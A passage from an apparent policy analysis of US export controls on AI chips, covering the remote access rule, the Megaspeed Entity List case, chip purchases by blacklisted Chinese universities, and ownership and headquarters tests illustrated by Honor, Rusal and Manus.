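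In the rule, BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Banks in Bosnia began to drop sanctioned customers when an American official similarly warned them that they had something to lose. Several Asian governments have already reacted. Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer scrutiny of data centres, saying the country did not want to be a transit point for chips bound for China (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Malaysia advised its data centres not to host or serve seven companies on the American blacklist, including Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (CNA, 2026, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). American export law does not oblige either government to help, but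 both want to keep buying American chips.

### The objections

Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and looking for ways to give local companies "trusted access" to chips. Garekar expects a two-tier market there, in which American cloud companies get an exemption and everyone else waits for licences, and thinks the rule could end the region's data centre boom. Even if the rule works, it seems to harm companies that have no Chinese customers, and it gives them a reason to look for suppliers outside American control.

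The choice of countries is also hard to check. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS gave no country-by-country account of its evidence, and did not explain how much of the problem came from missing licence requirements and how much from weak enforcement of existing rules. If smugglers were already breaking those rules, new ones may not stop them. Licensing may still help, because it makes buyers explain their purchases before the chips leave.

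Critics also objected to how the government made the rule. BIS used its powers under the 2018 law to put it into force without first asking for comments, which the public can submit until 19 January 2027. There was an argument for speed, because advance notice would have let buyers in the five countries rush in orders. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and it is harder to see why they did. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will have to interpret and enforce a text that other officials drafted, while the Commerce Department is under attack for its handling of chip exports. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested beforehand that issuing the rule could help the department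 answer its critics.

Along with the new requirements, BIS made claims about the legal status of data centres that had already been serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster considers these claims significant but contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice may now wonder whether BIS thinks they were breaking the law all along.

The most serious doubt is whether BIS can enforce the rule. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australia. Remote access also makes each inspection harder. An officer who visits a warehouse can count chips and compare serial numbers, but a rack of chips looks the same whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer is using it. To tell which, the officer needs customer contracts, payment records and logs of use,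 mostly from a company that may prefer not to share them, in a country where the officer has no power to demand them. UN investigators had a similar problem with banks in Liberia.

BIS will therefore depend on data centres to police their own customers, as the Security Council depends on banks. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), published a week before the rule, describes a department that is emphasising enforcement while engaging less with industry, and warns that compliance is becoming harder to manage. Data centres that cannot trace a customer's ultimate parent may turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, including small customers the rule does not restrict, like the banks that refuse whole countries. They may still accept a front company whose papers are in order.

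### The bill in Congress

The rule controls rentals indirectly. BIS still regulates the movement of a chip or a change in its use, and the remote customer matters because of what the supplier knows about them. One odd result is that the new requirement does not obviously reach a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and those chips have never left the United States.

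The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 law to let the Commerce Department control a foreign person's use of an American item over a network from a different location. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended, and passed the bill again in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It will lapse again unless the Senate also passes it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

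The Act would give BIS a firmer legal basis for regulating rentals than reinterpreting the word "transfer" would, and would make it harder for a later administration to argue that it lacks this power. But the Act would allow the department to write rules without requiring it to enforce them, and would not help a data centre in Johor find out who really owns its customer.

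## Megaspeed and other routes to restricted chips

Megaspeed International, a Singaporean company that rents out AI computing, imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into South-East Asia. In 2024, American officials began investigating whether it had helped Chinese customers get chips they could not legally buy. They added it to the Entity List in November 2026, about eighteen months after it apparently did most of its buying. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Also in November 2026, journalists reported that Chinese universities already on the Entity List had bought restricted Nvidia chips and recorded the purchases in procurement documents.

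### A cloud company with a Chinese past

Megaspeed split off in 2023 from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state-backed investors, according to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of a New York Times investigation. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China five months earlier. 7Road sold its Singapore subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company that Megaspeed's founder controlled, according to Thairath Online's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

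It can still be unclear who controls a company after a sale like this. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. This matters because American rules now treat a Singaporean company much more strictly if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

Estimates of what Megaspeed bought have grown. In October 2025 the New York Times put its purchases at about $2 billion. According to World Trade Scanner's summary, most of the chips came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States had sanctioned for aiding China's military. Bloomberg then used Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to estimate that Megaspeed had bought about 136,000 chips for at least $4.6 billion by November 2025. More than half were Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into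 China.

Even if all 136,000 chips had been older H100s, that would be more than four times the roughly 32,000 that could finish a frontier training run in three months. The customs data do not show whether Megaspeed ever ran that many together, or for whom.

Megaspeed made most of these purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required permits for South-East Asia from that date, but the Trump administration scrapped it. Buying before a deadline is legal, and an honest cloud company had as much reason to do it as a smuggler.

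Until the remote access rule of November 2026, it was also legal to rent the chips to Chinese companies as long as the chips stayed outside China. The New York Times reported that Megaspeed's chips were in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres and appeared to serve Chinese clients remotely. If that is all Megaspeed did, it gave Chinese developers a great deal of computing power without breaking the export rules.

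### Were all the chips there?

Some of the chips are suspected of having been moved elsewhere. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported far more chips than data on its usage could account for. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* describes equipment that should have been running but was still sealed in shipping crates, a Malaysian storefront without engineers, and ownership links to shell companies in Shanghai. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes a weekday visit to the Singapore office, where two employees were present.

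A small office proves little, since a cloud company can hire contractors and rent space in other firms' buildings. Sealed crates could mean that someone planned to ship the servers onward or that a data centre was behind schedule. The gap between imports and use is better evidence, because it can be checked against electricity consumption. With cooling and networking, 136,000 H100-class chips would draw about 190 megawatts, and Blackwell chips draw more. If the buildings used far less than that, many of the chips were not running there. Electricity records would not show whether those chips were in a warehouse in Johor or a data centre in Shenzhen.

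Nvidia defended its customer Megaspeed in October 2025. It said its staff had just revisited several Megaspeed sites and confirmed that the company was "running a small commercial cloud", MEXC reported. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's figures, because 136,000 advanced chips are too many for a small cloud. Either the customs data overstate how many chips Megaspeed kept, or Nvidia's staff saw only some of them.

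That month, Singapore's police confirmed they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of domestic law, according to Newsio. They detained the founder for questioning and restricted her travel, but later released her. Malaysia's trade ministry said at the time that it had no clear evidence of violations.

### Two years from suspicion to listing

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement of 16 November 2026. Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.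 The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The rush of buying in April and May 2025 came after Commerce had opened its investigation, so an Entity List entry at the end of 2024 could have blocked most of the chips. The actual entry came 17 months after the inspection.

By then Megaspeed had long since stopped buying. Tom's Hardware reports that the company ended all purchases of Nvidia hardware by mid-2025 and dropped plans to spend another $3.2 billion. Nvidia's refusal to sell is the most likely reason, although the arrival of investigators may have been enough on its own. A private company's decision, made about a month after a request for records, thus seems to have achieved most of what the listing was meant to do. However, Nvidia did not cut every tie. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's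 directory still named Megaspeed as a cloud partner in November 2026.

Commerce had defensible reasons to wait. BIS needs specific facts before it can list a company, and criminal investigators may not want to alert a suspect. The Justice Department had asked Commerce for the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). But these reasons weaken once federal agents have interviewed the suspect and the New York Times has reported on the investigation. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged how Commerce handled the case.

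The delay may also have had little to do with Megaspeed. BIS had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025. Before the Megaspeed rule, it had issued only two rules on the list in 2026, one removing a Turkish company and the other deleting two addresses of a company in Hong Kong. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) that a list loses value when it stops growing, because buying networks keep moving to new intermediaries.

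Masood Azhar needed China's help to stay off the UN list. Megaspeed may have needed no such help to stay off US lists, because the United States had almost stopped adding names to them.

### Access to the supplier

Nvidia sells most of the leading AI chips, so a customer it favours can get scarce products sooner and one it refuses has few good alternatives. A personal relationship therefore became part of the case. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang (no relation). Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November, hours before Commerce posted the listing.

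On 10 November a media report alleged that the affair helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach Chinese firms. *Chinese university on US blacklist bought Nvidia H200 AI chips* (lasereye, 2026), a post on the forum Free Republic, reproduces a news summary of that allegation. According to the summary, Nvidia's board was investigating whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted Jensen Huang, and the FBI was also looking into the matter.

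The relationship does not by itself show that Nvidia made any sale as a favour. The joint statement does not mention it, and Nvidia had ordinary commercial reasons to look after a customer that spent billions. The New York Times traced most of the purchases it found to Inspur's subsidiary, so Nvidia was often not the direct seller. Nvidia also put Megaspeed on its no-sell list while Jensen Huang was in charge. A favour could still have influenced earlier decisions, such as who got Blackwell chips first or how closely anyone checked the buyer. Nvidia's allocation records and internal messages would be much better evidence of that than the total value of shipments.

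Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation and says verifiable evidence does not support the reports about its business. An Nvidia shareholder has sued Jensen Huang and other directors and officers over statements related to Megaspeed. As of 24 November 2026, there were no reports of criminal charges against the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026).

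### Seven companies and no people

The listing rule, Federal Register document 2026-23999, took effect on 23 November. BIS justified it by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced computing goods or would do so. BIS did not state that any diversion had happened or name any chips, shipments or customers, and the Entity List's standard did not require it to.

BIS did not explain how the seven companies are connected either. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (2026) compared their addresses and aliases, which show some of the links. Other links come from press reports and the Malaysian government.

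| Company | Country in the listing | Visible connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | Also known as 7Road International |
| Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. | Thailand | Same 7Road alias |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Same three addresses as Speedmatrix |
| Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd. | Malaysia | Wholly owned by Megaspeed International |
| MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. | Malaysia | One address is next to a Speedmatrix address in a Johor shopping complex |
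| Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited | Singapore | Reported to be a subsidiary of Alibaba |
| Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. | Singapore | No shared address or alias |

BIS had to name Speedmatrix separately, although Megaspeed owns all of it, because the Affiliates Rule is suspended until 10 January 2027.

Even when a listing gives a company's name and addresses, people can disagree about which country the company is registered in, a question that doesn't arise for individuals on a UN list. BIS listed PT Megaspeed International under Malaysia, with three Malaysian addresses, but "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian limited company. *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry counted only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian.

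All seven names are companies. BIS listed neither the founder nor Alice Huang, although the Entity List can include individuals. Someone who left Megaspeed before November 2026 could therefore set up a new company that no supplier would find on the list.

The seven companies now need a licence for everything subject to American export rules, with a presumption of denial. Goods already on their way under a firm order when the rule took effect could still arrive until 23 December. The listing does not remove the chips that Megaspeed already has.

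Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use every legal means to protect its rights, but those means are limited because American courts can hardly review the evidence behind an Entity List entry. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the investigation of Megaspeed was continuing and he did not want companies to use his country as "a conduit" around American controls. Malaysia had seen no clear evidence a year earlier, but it advised data centres to avoid the seven companies. That advice could do more than the licence requirement, because a cloud company that has stopped buying chips still needs buildings and electricity for the chips it already has.

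### Two chips in Xi'an

Northwestern Polytechnical University, in Xi'an, China, researches military aircraft, missiles and satellites. The United States put it on the Entity List in 2001 and tightened the restrictions in 2019. Reuters reported that the university nevertheless bought two Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026 from a local supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000 (Baptista, 2026, *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*).

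The two chips would need about 4,000 years for a training run of 10^26 operations, but they have enough memory to run a model with more than 200 billion weights, which is enough for many research projects. The university also signed five contracts in 2026 to rent computing power from Chinese companies, which gave it access to H200s and other advanced Nvidia chips. If those contracts covered more than a handful of chips, they mattered more than the purchase.

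Reuters reviewed 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026 and found that universities and research institutes besides Northwestern Polytechnical had bought restricted chips or rented access to them through domestic suppliers. CNN found that at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying such chips in recent years. Two of them, known for their military ties, had done so within the past few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

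The listing may at least have raised the price. The university paid about $61,500 a chip, nearly twice the average value of a chip in Megaspeed's imports. The comparison is crude because the products differ and small orders cost more per chip. At that markup, a well-funded laboratory can still afford two chips, but a developer that needs 32,000 would pay almost $900 million extra.

### How chips get into China

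The procurement records do not show how Shaanxi Bosuan got its H200s. The chips may have entered China legally under a licence for another buyer, or someone may have smuggled them in.

C4ADS identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders diverted to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, roughly the price of one server with eight chips. The true total is almost certainly higher, because C4ADS had only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

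Other suspected schemes are much larger. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that a firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative was suspected of helping to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers to China, according to Reuters. The Commerce and Justice departments say prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations involving billions of dollars. Charges are only allegations, but they identify the shipments and the people, which the Megaspeed listing does not.

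Investigators often lose track of chips when they cross a border. In March 2025 Singapore was investigating possible fraud over Dell and Super Micro servers that had gone to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips. The minister in charge, K. Shanmugam, could not say whether the servers had stayed there, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Singapore had to ask Malaysia and the United States for help. The UN investigators who followed the Saleh family's money through the Emirates had similar trouble, though a bank transfer at least leaves a record at both ends.

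### Concealment, connections and legal rentals

PLC Investments, the suspected front for Charles Taylor, refused to show UN investigators its documents. Megaspeed was much more visible. It imported chips through customs under its own group's names and advertised itself as a "premier business partner of Nvidia", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. It is still unclear who is behind the company and where all its chips went. If the suspicions are right, visibility was an advantage, because a real cloud business has a plausible reason to order 136,000 chips, which a shell company with only a postal address would have struggled to provide.

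The Chinese universities had no need to hide from their own government, because an American listing has no legal force in China. The Serbian road agency that went on paying a sanctioned builder was in a similar position. Only the universities' suppliers had something to conceal, and only from Nvidia and American officials. Listing more universities would therefore change little unless the United States could also find the suppliers and cut them off.

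Megaspeed does not seem to have had that kind of government protection. Singapore's police joined the inspection, and Malaysia eventually turned against the company. Megaspeed's alleged connection was to a seller, Nvidia, and the UN cases offer little guidance on connections of that kind. A listed person can usually find another bank, but a chip buyer may have no other supplier if Nvidia refuses. A contact at Nvidia could therefore be more useful to a buyer than a contact in government, at least until Nvidia decides to stop selling.

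A Chinese developer that trained a model on chips rented from Megaspeed in Johor in 2025 defeated the purpose of the American controls without breaking the rules. Rental involved neither concealment nor favouritism. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) refers to billion-dollar prepayments for AI computing, which would also be consistent with legal business. To prove illegal diversion, prosecutors would have to show that chips went to China or to some other forbidden user, not just that Chinese customers made large payments.

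Members of both parties in Congress want chip-tracking requirements, according to *Chinese university bought chips despite U.S. blacklist* (2026). A location signal could show that a chip had moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but it could not identify a customer in Shenzhen who was using a chip in Johor remotely.

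## Firms that are restructured, sold or moved

A UN list entry for a person stays useful because a person cannot be divided or merged with someone else. Masood Azhar would still be the listed man if he got a new passport or spelled his name differently. But a company's name, owners, managers, engineers, chips and legal home are separate, and lawyers can split them up and recombine them within weeks. Afterwards it may be unclear which of the pieces, if any, is the company that the government listed.

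The UN has a little experience with this problem because it also lists organisations. It treated Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, for example, as the Al-Nusrah Front under a new name. The problem is marginal for the UN but would be central to a list of AI developers. American officials have tried to solve it with two tests that do not depend on names. They check who holds a company's shares (an ownership test) and where the company or its ultimate parent is based (a headquarters test).

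### The arithmetic of a 50% test

For most of the Entity List's history, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied a listing only to companies that were not "legally distinct" from the listed one. A listing covered a branch in the same country, even if it used another name, but not a subsidiary, even if the listed company owned all of it. The bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) acknowledges that listed companies could escape by creating new foreign companies, and that BIS then had to spend time adding each of these to the list.

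That document, the Affiliates Rule, adopts a test that the US Treasury has long used for financial sanctions: a foreign company falls under the restrictions if listed parties own 50% or more of it, directly or through other companies. Suppose a listed firm, A, owns 60% of B, and B owns 60% of C. If every company paid out all its profits, A would receive 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of C's. The rule still covers C because it applies the test to each company in turn. B takes on A's restrictions because A owns most of B, and C takes them on because B owns most of C. The test is based on control rather than profit, since A can choose B's directors, who can choose C's.

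BIS also adds together the stakes of different listed owners, whether or not they cooperate. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply.

| Holdings (A is listed, B and C are not) | Share that counts | Economic share of C | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 60% of B, which owns 60% of C | 60% | 36% | Yes |
| Two listed firms own 25% each of C | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| Two listed firms own 35% and 15% of B, which owns 50% of C | 50% | 25% | Yes |
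| A owns 49% of C and runs it under a contract | 49% | 49% | No |
| A owns 40% of C and 49% of B, which owns the other 60% of C | 40% | 69.4% | No |

The last row assumes that BIS counts ownership the way the Treasury does, as BIS says it aims to. A owns just under half of B, so none of B's 60% stake in C counts. A could therefore be entitled to more than two-thirds of C's profits without the rule covering C.

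Selling down to 49% is simpler. A listed firm that owns 60% of a subsidiary can sell an 11% stake and keep control through a contract that lets it appoint the managers, or through a licence for software the subsidiary needs. Control by contract is routine among Chinese technology firms. Alibaba's shareholders own a Cayman Islands company that controls parts of the Chinese business through contracts, because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of those parts.

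BIS anticipated some of this. It told suppliers to treat a large minority stake or shared directors as a warning sign and enquire further. A supplier that knows of a listed owner but cannot work out the percentage must settle the question or apply for a licence, and it can be liable even for an honest mistake. BIS can also list a 49% subsidiary by name. Cutting a listed firm's stake to 49% therefore doesn't guarantee a supply of chips, but it means the supplier's lawyers must judge whether to allow a sale that would otherwise be clearly prohibited.

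BIS invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower. A 25% threshold would cover more companies in which a listed firm is only an investor, and an owner could still avoid it by selling down to 24%. The UN's asset freeze avoids this problem by setting no threshold and covering whatever a listed party owns or controls. But a bank then has to decide what counts as control, whereas a chip seller applying a percentage rule can sometimes look up the stake in a register.

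BIS expected the change to the Entity List to produce 170 more licence applications a year, which is a small number for a rule that covers the subsidiaries of thousands of listed parties. It may have assumed that most suppliers would drop these customers rather than apply for a licence.

### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. In October, China greatly widened its own export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets and electronics. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and on 30 October the United States announced that it would suspend the rule for a year. The suspension began on 10 November. China agreed in return to suspend its new rare earth controls for the same period, according to *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a note by Egan, Fisch and colleagues from the law firm Skadden. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, noted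 that the American suspension depended on the wider trade agreement staying in good standing.

A year later the two governments extended their suspensions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the American suspension until 10 January 2027 without giving a reason. It was probably a response to China's extension of its pause on rare earth controls to the same date, which AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China can also bargain with its own list of 16 American entities, which it put under export controls in April 2025. It extended its suspension of those controls for the same two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

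To keep one man, Azhar, off the UN list, China had to defend him repeatedly, which somewhat damaged its reputation. The trade deal relaxed restrictions on a whole class of companies at once, without anyone having to make a case for any of them. It also helped companies whose governments had no part in the talks. Egan and colleagues note that BIS suspended the rule for the affiliates of all listed parties, so a listed Russian company's subsidiary in Turkey gained the same relief as a listed Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

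Listed companies also learned from the suspension when the restrictions might return. A year is long enough to sell shares, find friendly new owners or stock up on parts. UN targets such as Ali Abdullah Saleh also had months of warning, but they weren't given a date when sanctions might begin.

The suspension does less damage to controls on the most advanced AI chips than it seems to. It left in place the separate licence requirements for companies headquartered in China, and the remote access rule came out during the truce. The suspension matters more for other goods, and for listed companies based outside China, such as Megaspeed.

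### Inspur's subsidiaries and Sugon's former managers

BIS had no ownership test when it listed Inspur Group, the parent company, in March 2023. Chip companies therefore had to work out whether they could still supply its subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. Reuters could not establish whether Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, continued to supply them.

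Two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added 12 organisations, including six Inspur subsidiaries. BIS said the six contributed directly to Inspur's development of supercomputers for military use. If they were already doing so in 2023, an ownership test would have avoided a two-year delay in restricting every subsidiary in which Inspur held at least half the shares. But the Affiliates Rule applies only to foreign companies, so it would not have covered Inspur's American subsidiary, which reportedly supplied most of the Nvidia chips that Megaspeed bought.

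The same batch of listings included Nettrix, a server maker that posed a harder problem. *US closes some tech export control*, from the Chinese politics newsletter Sinocism, calls Nettrix an "effective cutout", apparently for Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker that BIS listed in June 2019. The New York Times reported in 2024 that former Sugon executives had founded Nettrix about six months after that listing. BIS listed Nettrix more than five years after it was founded.

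If the founders own such a company themselves, no ownership test will connect it to their old employer. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the founders are secretly working for that employer or simply left a company that could no longer buy parts, because in both cases the new firm would have some of the same engineers and probably some of the same customers. To tell the difference, an investigator would need evidence that money, equipment or orders still pass between the two companies.

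### Honor and Rusal

BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, and in 2020 it cut the company off from most foreign chips made with American technology. That November Huawei sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of dealers and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Huawei said it would keep no shares and have no say in the business. Honor kept most of its managers and more than 7,000 staff, and by January 2021 it had agreements with American suppliers, including Qualcomm and Intel.

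An ownership test cannot cover a company in which the listed party owns nothing. Some members of Congress asked the Commerce Department to add Honor to the Entity List anyway. In September 2021 the Washington Post reported that officials had split evenly, with the Defense and Energy departments in favour and Commerce and State against. The Entity List committee needs a majority to add a name, so the tie kept Honor off the list.

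Whether Huawei's sale of Honor counts as evasion depends on what the listing was for. If the aim was to weaken Huawei, the listing worked, because Honor had been selling about 70 million phones a year and Huawei was a much smaller phone company without it. But the same engineers went on designing phones with American chips. This hardly matters for phones, but it would for AI, because a government that lists an AI developer is worried about what its researchers can build. If they could all move to a new owner and buy chips again, the listing would do little except hurt the seller.

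The Treasury allowed a more complicated sale in the case of Rusal, a Russian company that made about 6% of the world's aluminium. In April 2018 it sanctioned Oleg Deripaska, a Russian metals magnate, and several companies he controlled, including Rusal and its main shareholder, En+. Deripaska held about 70% of En+, but En+ held only 48% of Rusal. The 50% test alone would therefore not have covered Rusal, but the Treasury named it separately.

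Aluminium prices rose by more than a quarter within two weeks, and European manufacturers feared shortages. The Treasury postponed the sanctions' full effect several times while it negotiated. In January 2019 it lifted them from both companies under these terms:

- Deripaska cut his stake in En+ to just under 45%.
- He could vote no more than 35% of the shares, and independent trustees would vote the rest of his stake.
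- Independent directors would hold eight of the twelve seats on the En+ board.
- The companies would report regularly to the Treasury.

Deripaska himself stayed on the list.

The New York Times obtained a document showing that Deripaska, his foundation and relatives by marriage would still own more than half of En+ between them. The Treasury replied that ownership mattered less than voting rights, which it had limited. Many in Congress thought this was not enough. The House voted 362 to 53 to block the deal, and 57 senators voted the same way, three short of the number needed.

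The Treasury used the companies' need for customers and credit to make their owner give up control, a concession it could hardly have got from a person alone. It could write the terms in detail because a company has a board and a share register. But the companies also had leverage that the Ivorian politicians on the UN list lacked, because car factories and drinks-can makers needed Rusal's metal. A large cloud provider with thousands of business customers would be in a position much more like Rusal's.

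### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Engineers at a Beijing company founded in April 2022 developed its early version, according to a chronology in Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an article by a Chinese disputes lawyer. A sister company in Singapore followed in about 2023. In the summer of 2025 the business moved its headquarters to Singapore, laid off staff in China and removed its Chinese online presence, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

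The move took Manus out of reach of American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies and of Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). It was also fairly easy, because Manus ran on Western companies' large language models and had no training cluster to ship. By December, Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco. Meta bought it that month for more than $2 billion.

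On 27 April 2026 China's state planning agency prohibited the foreign acquisition of the "Manus project" and ordered the parties to undo it, although formally an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chambers suggests that the word "project" allowed the agency to look beyond the Singaporean company's shares to the technology and the team, which had come from China. The decision gave no reasons and did not define the project. Chinese law allows no appeal against the decision.

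By then Meta had completed the purchase and integrated Manus into its operations, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026). China could still enforce its order, presumably because it had power over the people involved as well as the paperwork. The Peninsula's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026) cites media reports from March that China had stopped two of the co-founders from leaving the country.

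In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) described a plan to turn Manus into a joint venture incorporated in China. In July, DoNews' *消息称腾讯牵头回购Manus* reported a different plan, under which the Chinese technology company Tencent would be the largest shareholder but would not control Manus, which would stay in Singapore. Tencent and two investment firms were to buy Meta's shares for roughly what Meta had paid, according to 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026). In August Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and would delete some users' data from after the purchase. By September its original founders were running it independently again, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

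The American remote access rule did not exist for most of this time. If it had, officials applying its headquarters test would have had to keep changing their answer.

| Period | Headquarters | Main owners | Likely result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until mid-2025 | China | Founders and investors | Covered |
| Mid-2025 to December 2025 | Singapore | Founders and investors | Not covered |
| December 2025 to August 2026 | Singapore | Meta | Not covered |
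| Under the reported buyback | Singapore | Tencent the largest, without control | Probably not covered |
| If it became a Chinese joint venture | China | Not settled | Covered |

The product and the founders stayed the same throughout, and China's officials followed them. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, Zhou (2026) argues that Chinese regulators put substance before form. Their test for control is much looser than a fixed ownership threshold. He explains that it includes stakes below 50% that carry enough votes to influence major decisions, and any other power to influence a company's business, staff, finances or technology.

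A loose test suits a government that is reviewing one deal and can question the people involved. It is much harder to use in export controls, where thousands of suppliers must apply the test before each sale and can face penalties if they get it wrong. Those suppliers would probably refuse any firm with Chinese founders. Chambers says the Chinese approach is hard to evade but has a similar problem, because nobody can tell in advance how strong a connection to China is enough.

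### Where a headquarters test fails

A company's headquarters is still a better test than its place of registration. Alibaba and Tencent are both registered in the Cayman Islands but have their headquarters in China. The location of a headquarters can also be ambiguous, though. If a developer moved its chief executive and board meetings to Singapore but left a thousand engineers in Hangzhou, a data centre operator in Johor would have to decide which city to treat as the headquarters.

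China's government makes such moves less likely. The American Bazaar's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that the government has stepped up efforts to discourage AI founders from taking their businesses abroad. It wants to keep the technology in China, but this also keeps Chinese developers within the American definition of a Chinese company. The United States can't rely on this, since China could allow a move that served its own interests.

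Joint ventures raise a different problem. Suppose a Chinese cloud company owns 49% of a venture in Abu Dhabi and an Emirati fund owns 51%. The venture is headquartered in the Emirates, and under a majority test its parent is too. But a minority owner may still have control, as UN investigators believed Khaled Saleh did at an Emirati company in which he held 49%. The remote access rule would stop the Chinese partner from renting the venture's chips, but the venture could train a model itself and share the results with both owners. If each partner owned 50%, the Affiliates Rule would cover the venture if the Chinese partner were on the Entity List, while a headquarters test would not clearly identify the parent.

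When BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, it also issued a temporary licence that allowed sales to certain joint ventures with American or allied companies, according to Egan and colleagues. Without the licence, a minority partner's factory could have lost its suppliers immediately because the other owner was listed.

New companies that former staff set up abroad are the hardest to cover. If five engineers leave a listed Chinese developer, raise money from unconnected investors and open an office in Singapore, neither an ownership test nor a headquarters test would cover their company. That is probably the right result, since they may have left because they wanted nothing more to do with their employer. A rule broad enough to include them would have to use nationality or past employment, and would restrict many people who had done nothing wrong. Nettrix, by contrast, was based in China, so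 a headquarters test would have covered it from its first day without any evidence about its founders' motives.

### Why firms can still be easier to constrain

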